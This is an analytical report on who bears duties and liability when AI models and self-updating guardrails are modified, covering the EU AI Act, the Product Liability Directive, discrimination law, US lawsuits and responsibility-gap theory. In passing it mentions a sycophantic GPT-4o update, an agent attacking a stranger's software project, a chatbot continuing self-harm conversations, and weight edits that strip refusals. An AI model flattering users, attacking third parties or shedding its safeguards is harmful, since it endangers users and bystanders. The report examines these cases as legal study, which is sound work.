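The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that removing a biology filter significantly changes systemic risk. Others would dispute this, because the guidelines mostly discuss further training. Endal, Vcric and colleagues note in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025) that the threshold can miss changes that need little compute but greatly affect risk. They add that companies may be unable to calculate it without information from the original developer, and that the Commission expects only a few modifiers to become model providers.

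Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for a modified model's compliance when the modification falls below the threshold, even though the Act doesn't require the modifier to report the change. Orrick therefore advises developers to require notice, audit rights and reimbursement of fines in their contracts. The guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold, so Orrick suggests keeping a running total.

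It is also unclear whether a company becomes a model's provider by putting its own brand on it. Hacker and Holweg think that a company offering a model as "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as its provider, by analogy with the rule on relabelled high-risk systems. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold GPT-4 chatbots under its own brand after changing only the prompts and the documents the chatbots could search. The company concluded that it wasn't a model provider. Both views could be right if the brand belonged to the chatbot service and didn't suggest that the company had helped develop the model.

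### A test that also looks at risk

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who might be harmed by a change and how badly. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. A company could count as a provider under either the threshold or the scan, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

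| Change to a general-purpose model | Likely result under the test |
|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Not a new provider, unless the prompt asks for something like hate speech or deception |
| A filter applied to the model's answers | Usually not a new provider, but the company still has to scan for consequences |
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | Not a new provider |
| Retrieval from nuclear safety records | A new provider if the scan finds a major risk |
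| Light training on biased data | A new provider, even with little compute |
| Altering the weights to remove refusals | A new provider |

Scanning a changed model for major risks is a better test of danger than measuring compute, since a small amount of bad training data can change a model's behaviour widely, but the result is less predictable. The company making the change does the scanning, and it takes on expensive duties if it finds a major risk.

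The test would still leave many serious harms to other laws. Hacker and Holweg discuss a maintenance assistant that relies on an outdated manual and endangers workers. They wouldn't treat the company as a model provider for this, because tests of the model might not reveal that the manual was wrong, and the company could already be sued for negligence. By the same reasoning, the high-risk rules and discrimination law would still govern the career-gap rule. No one would have scanned that rule before it took effect, either.

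### Who owns the risk inside a company

Identifying the responsible company doesn't settle who inside it is accountable for a change. The European Commission's Code of Practice sets out four responsibilities for developers of models with systemic risk. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical case in which a company narrows its biology filter.

| Responsibility | Suggested holder | Role in the filter change |
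|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board | Checks that the company's process can catch a dangerous change |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product | Decide on the change and answer for its results |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Examines the tests before and after the change |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Confirms that staff followed the process |

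The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on the allocation of responsibility for risk, on the grounds that this is where clarification is most needed. It interprets the Code's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist.

The people who own the risk under this arrangement also want to launch the product, so the Code recommends that a separate executive monitor them, but it doesn't explicitly give that executive a veto. The people at OpenAI who approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts might have overruled a chief risk officer too. The Code does ask companies to let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, but sycophancy may not have counted as a systemic risk. Risk owners can also delegate to operational managers, so the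 person named on a particular filter change may be fairly junior.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a company can use the Code to help demonstrate compliance, but only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

Companies assign responsibility for AI governance to different teams. WitnessAI cites a survey by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in which privacy teams were mainly responsible in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in 5%. If a guardrail learns a bad rule overnight, each team may believe that another is monitoring it.

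### Compensation for injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

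The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or a lost job is not enough on its own, so the rejected applicant would normally have to rely on other laws.

To see how the Directive works, suppose a consumer health app uses the same kind of guardrail as the recruitment tool. Users complain that the guardrail blocks questions about missed doses, and it learns to allow them. The app then tells a user to take a double dose, and she ends up in hospital.

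The app's maker can't defend itself by showing that the app was safe on the day of sale. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A maker can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. Being able to send updates to the product counts as control. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

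The guardrail's supplier may be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the user can claim the full amount from either company. Anyone outside the app maker's control who substantially modified the app and put it back on the market would count as a manufacturer, but wouldn't be liable for defects in parts the modification hadn't affected. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer under the liability rules, so that companies wouldn't have to apply two definitions of the same term.

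Substantial modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire. Under the Directive's preamble, a product that substantially modifies itself through learning counts as newly marketed when the modification happens. An app sold in 2025 could therefore arguably come under the new rules if it substantially modified itself through learning in 2027.

### Evidence and presumptions

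Injured people rarely have access to a company's logs. Under the Directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

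When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to disprove either presumption. Hacker and Holweg call this a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof" for machine learning. That seems slightly too strong, since the claimant still has to show likelihood.

A company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. The maker of a guardrail like AdaptiveGuard could truthfully say that it had overwritten the old weights, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose. The claimant could still rely on the presumption for complex cases. But companies shouldn't benefit from deleting old versions, and a duty to keep them would be simpler.

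### Compensation for the rejected applicant

The applicant's best claim is probably under discrimination law, and the obvious defendant is the retailer, as the prospective employer. Hacker and Holweg explain that liability for discrimination in the EU is strict, so she doesn't need to prove fault. Everyone who contributed significantly to causing the harm may be liable for the full amount. But the EU's equality directives date from the 2000s and contain no rules for dividing liability among AI companies.

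Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original already discriminates in the same way, its developer shares liability and may have to reimburse the other liable parties. If only the modified version discriminates, the original developer pays nothing.

This works well when a company adds a fault, for instance by training a model on biased data, but it can go wrong when the company removes a protection. Suppose the investigator who replayed the applicant's case also ran the model with no guardrail.

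| What the investigator runs | Runs in which she misses the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Bare model, no guardrail | 45 of 100 |
| Model with the guardrail as first tested | 3 of 100 |
| Model with the guardrail and the career-gap rule | 41 of 100 |

When a safeguard change causes the harm, it is fairer to compare the finished tool with the version that had the previous safeguard than with the bare model, because the software company knew that the model needed a guardrail for this job and had one that worked. The finished tool looks no worse than the bare model, so that comparison would seem to put the model developer at fault. The developer might still owe some compensation if it had failed to warn customers about the model's bias.

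The applicant could also sue for negligence under national law. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box. The suggestions reflected what other people had typed, but Google had to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the principle also applies to generative AI and to companies that customise it. So a software company would gain little by arguing that the tool had learned its rule from recruiters. But an applicant ranked before anyone had complained has a weaker case than one ranked a month after the first complaint.

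Hacker and Holweg also expect that some national laws will let people sue a company for breaking the AI Act. Such claims can't rely on the Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027. In negligence cases, the claimant usually still has to prove fault, which is extremely hard when four or five companies contributed to a decision. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier but withdrew it. The European Parliament member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an October podcast (Jahangir, 2026).

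Contracts determine who ultimately pays. The software company could promise to repay whatever the retailer owed because of a learned rule, and demand the same promise from the guardrail supplier. These promises don't reduce what the applicant can claim, and they depend on the company that made them being able to pay.

### Lawsuits and proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so people mostly sue under state law on defective products and negligence. One case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, directly concerns a safety policy that changed after release. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm twice, first in May 2024 by replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to continue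 them, and again in February 2025, two months before their son's death, by taking self-harm off its list of prohibited content.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The court had not yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its behaviour rules, so the parents can easily show that the wording changed. They will find it harder to show when the change reached the model and whether the older rules would have led to different answers. The argument about misuse also depends on what OpenAI could foresee. Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision that says failing to design against foreseeable misuse can make a product defective, though that decision doesn't bind a Californian court.

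In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would fit a case where an agent attacks a stranger's software project, because the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody intended the attack. It is less clear whether a low ranking in a hiring tool would count as a model's "action", or whether the developer should pay when another company's guardrail caused the low ranking.

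### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may deserve blame for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that forms its own rules while in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

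The career-gap rule, which no person wrote or read before it took effect, looks like a good example.

Deborah Johnson (2015) replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that such gaps depend on human choices. People decide whether to release a machine they can't predict, and they can agree in advance who will answer for it. In the recruitment example, someone chose to let "allow" rules take effect without review and left applicants with career breaks out of the test. Nobody could have predicted the exact rule, but it was easy to foresee that a hiring tool might learn to treat women returning from leave unfairly.

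The law also doesn't always require the kind of control that Matthias had in mind. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer for a defect it took care to avoid. Under strict liability, people can therefore receive compensation without anyone first deciding who deserves blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that a problem remains because people who have suffered harm often want someone to be punished, and there may be no suitable person to punish. A company might then blame a junior employee who had little influence over the outcome.

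Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are several gaps, which need different remedies. They separate blame for harm from the ability to explain one's actions to others, the duty of officials to answer to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. The distinction is useful here because a payment from the retailer's insurer could compensate the applicant in full without anyone explaining why the tool had marked her down or making sure it wouldn't happen to another woman.

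Matthias's argument is most convincing for harms that no reasonable test could have revealed. With self-updating safeguards, a company could also use it as an excuse, because the company can create the unpredictability itself by switching off review. A company that lets software generate its safety rules should be as responsible for those rules as if its staff had written them.

### Duties and liability in the recruitment example

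The table assumes that the applicant is in the EU, that the high-risk rules already apply, and that the career-gap rule was a substantial modification the software company hadn't planned for. No court has decided such a case, so the entries on liability show the most likely outcomes, not settled law.

| Party | Main duty | Liability to the applicant | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
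| Software company | As provider, it must keep the tool compliant, reassess it after the change, correct it and report a serious incident | Probable under discrimination law, or for negligence if it failed to test for career breaks | Probably the largest share, unless its supplier agreed to repay it |
| Guardrail supplier | It must give the software company the information and access set out in their written agreement | Possible, since its guardrail wrote the rule | Depends on that agreement and on whether it hid how easily rules could form |
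| Retailer | As deployer, it must oversee and monitor the tool, inform applicants and report risks | Very likely, as the prospective employer | It could recover much of the cost from the software company, but less if it ignored warning signs |
| Recruiters | They must follow the retailer's procedures; the Act gives them no provider duties for honest reports | Unlikely for honest reports | The retailer, as their employer |
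| Model developer | It must document the model for companies that build on it | Unlikely, unless the model was biased and it gave no adequate warning | Little or nothing |
| Hosting company | It must meet its written agreement if it supplies a service for the tool | Unlikely, unless it changed the model or a filter without notice | Little or nothing |
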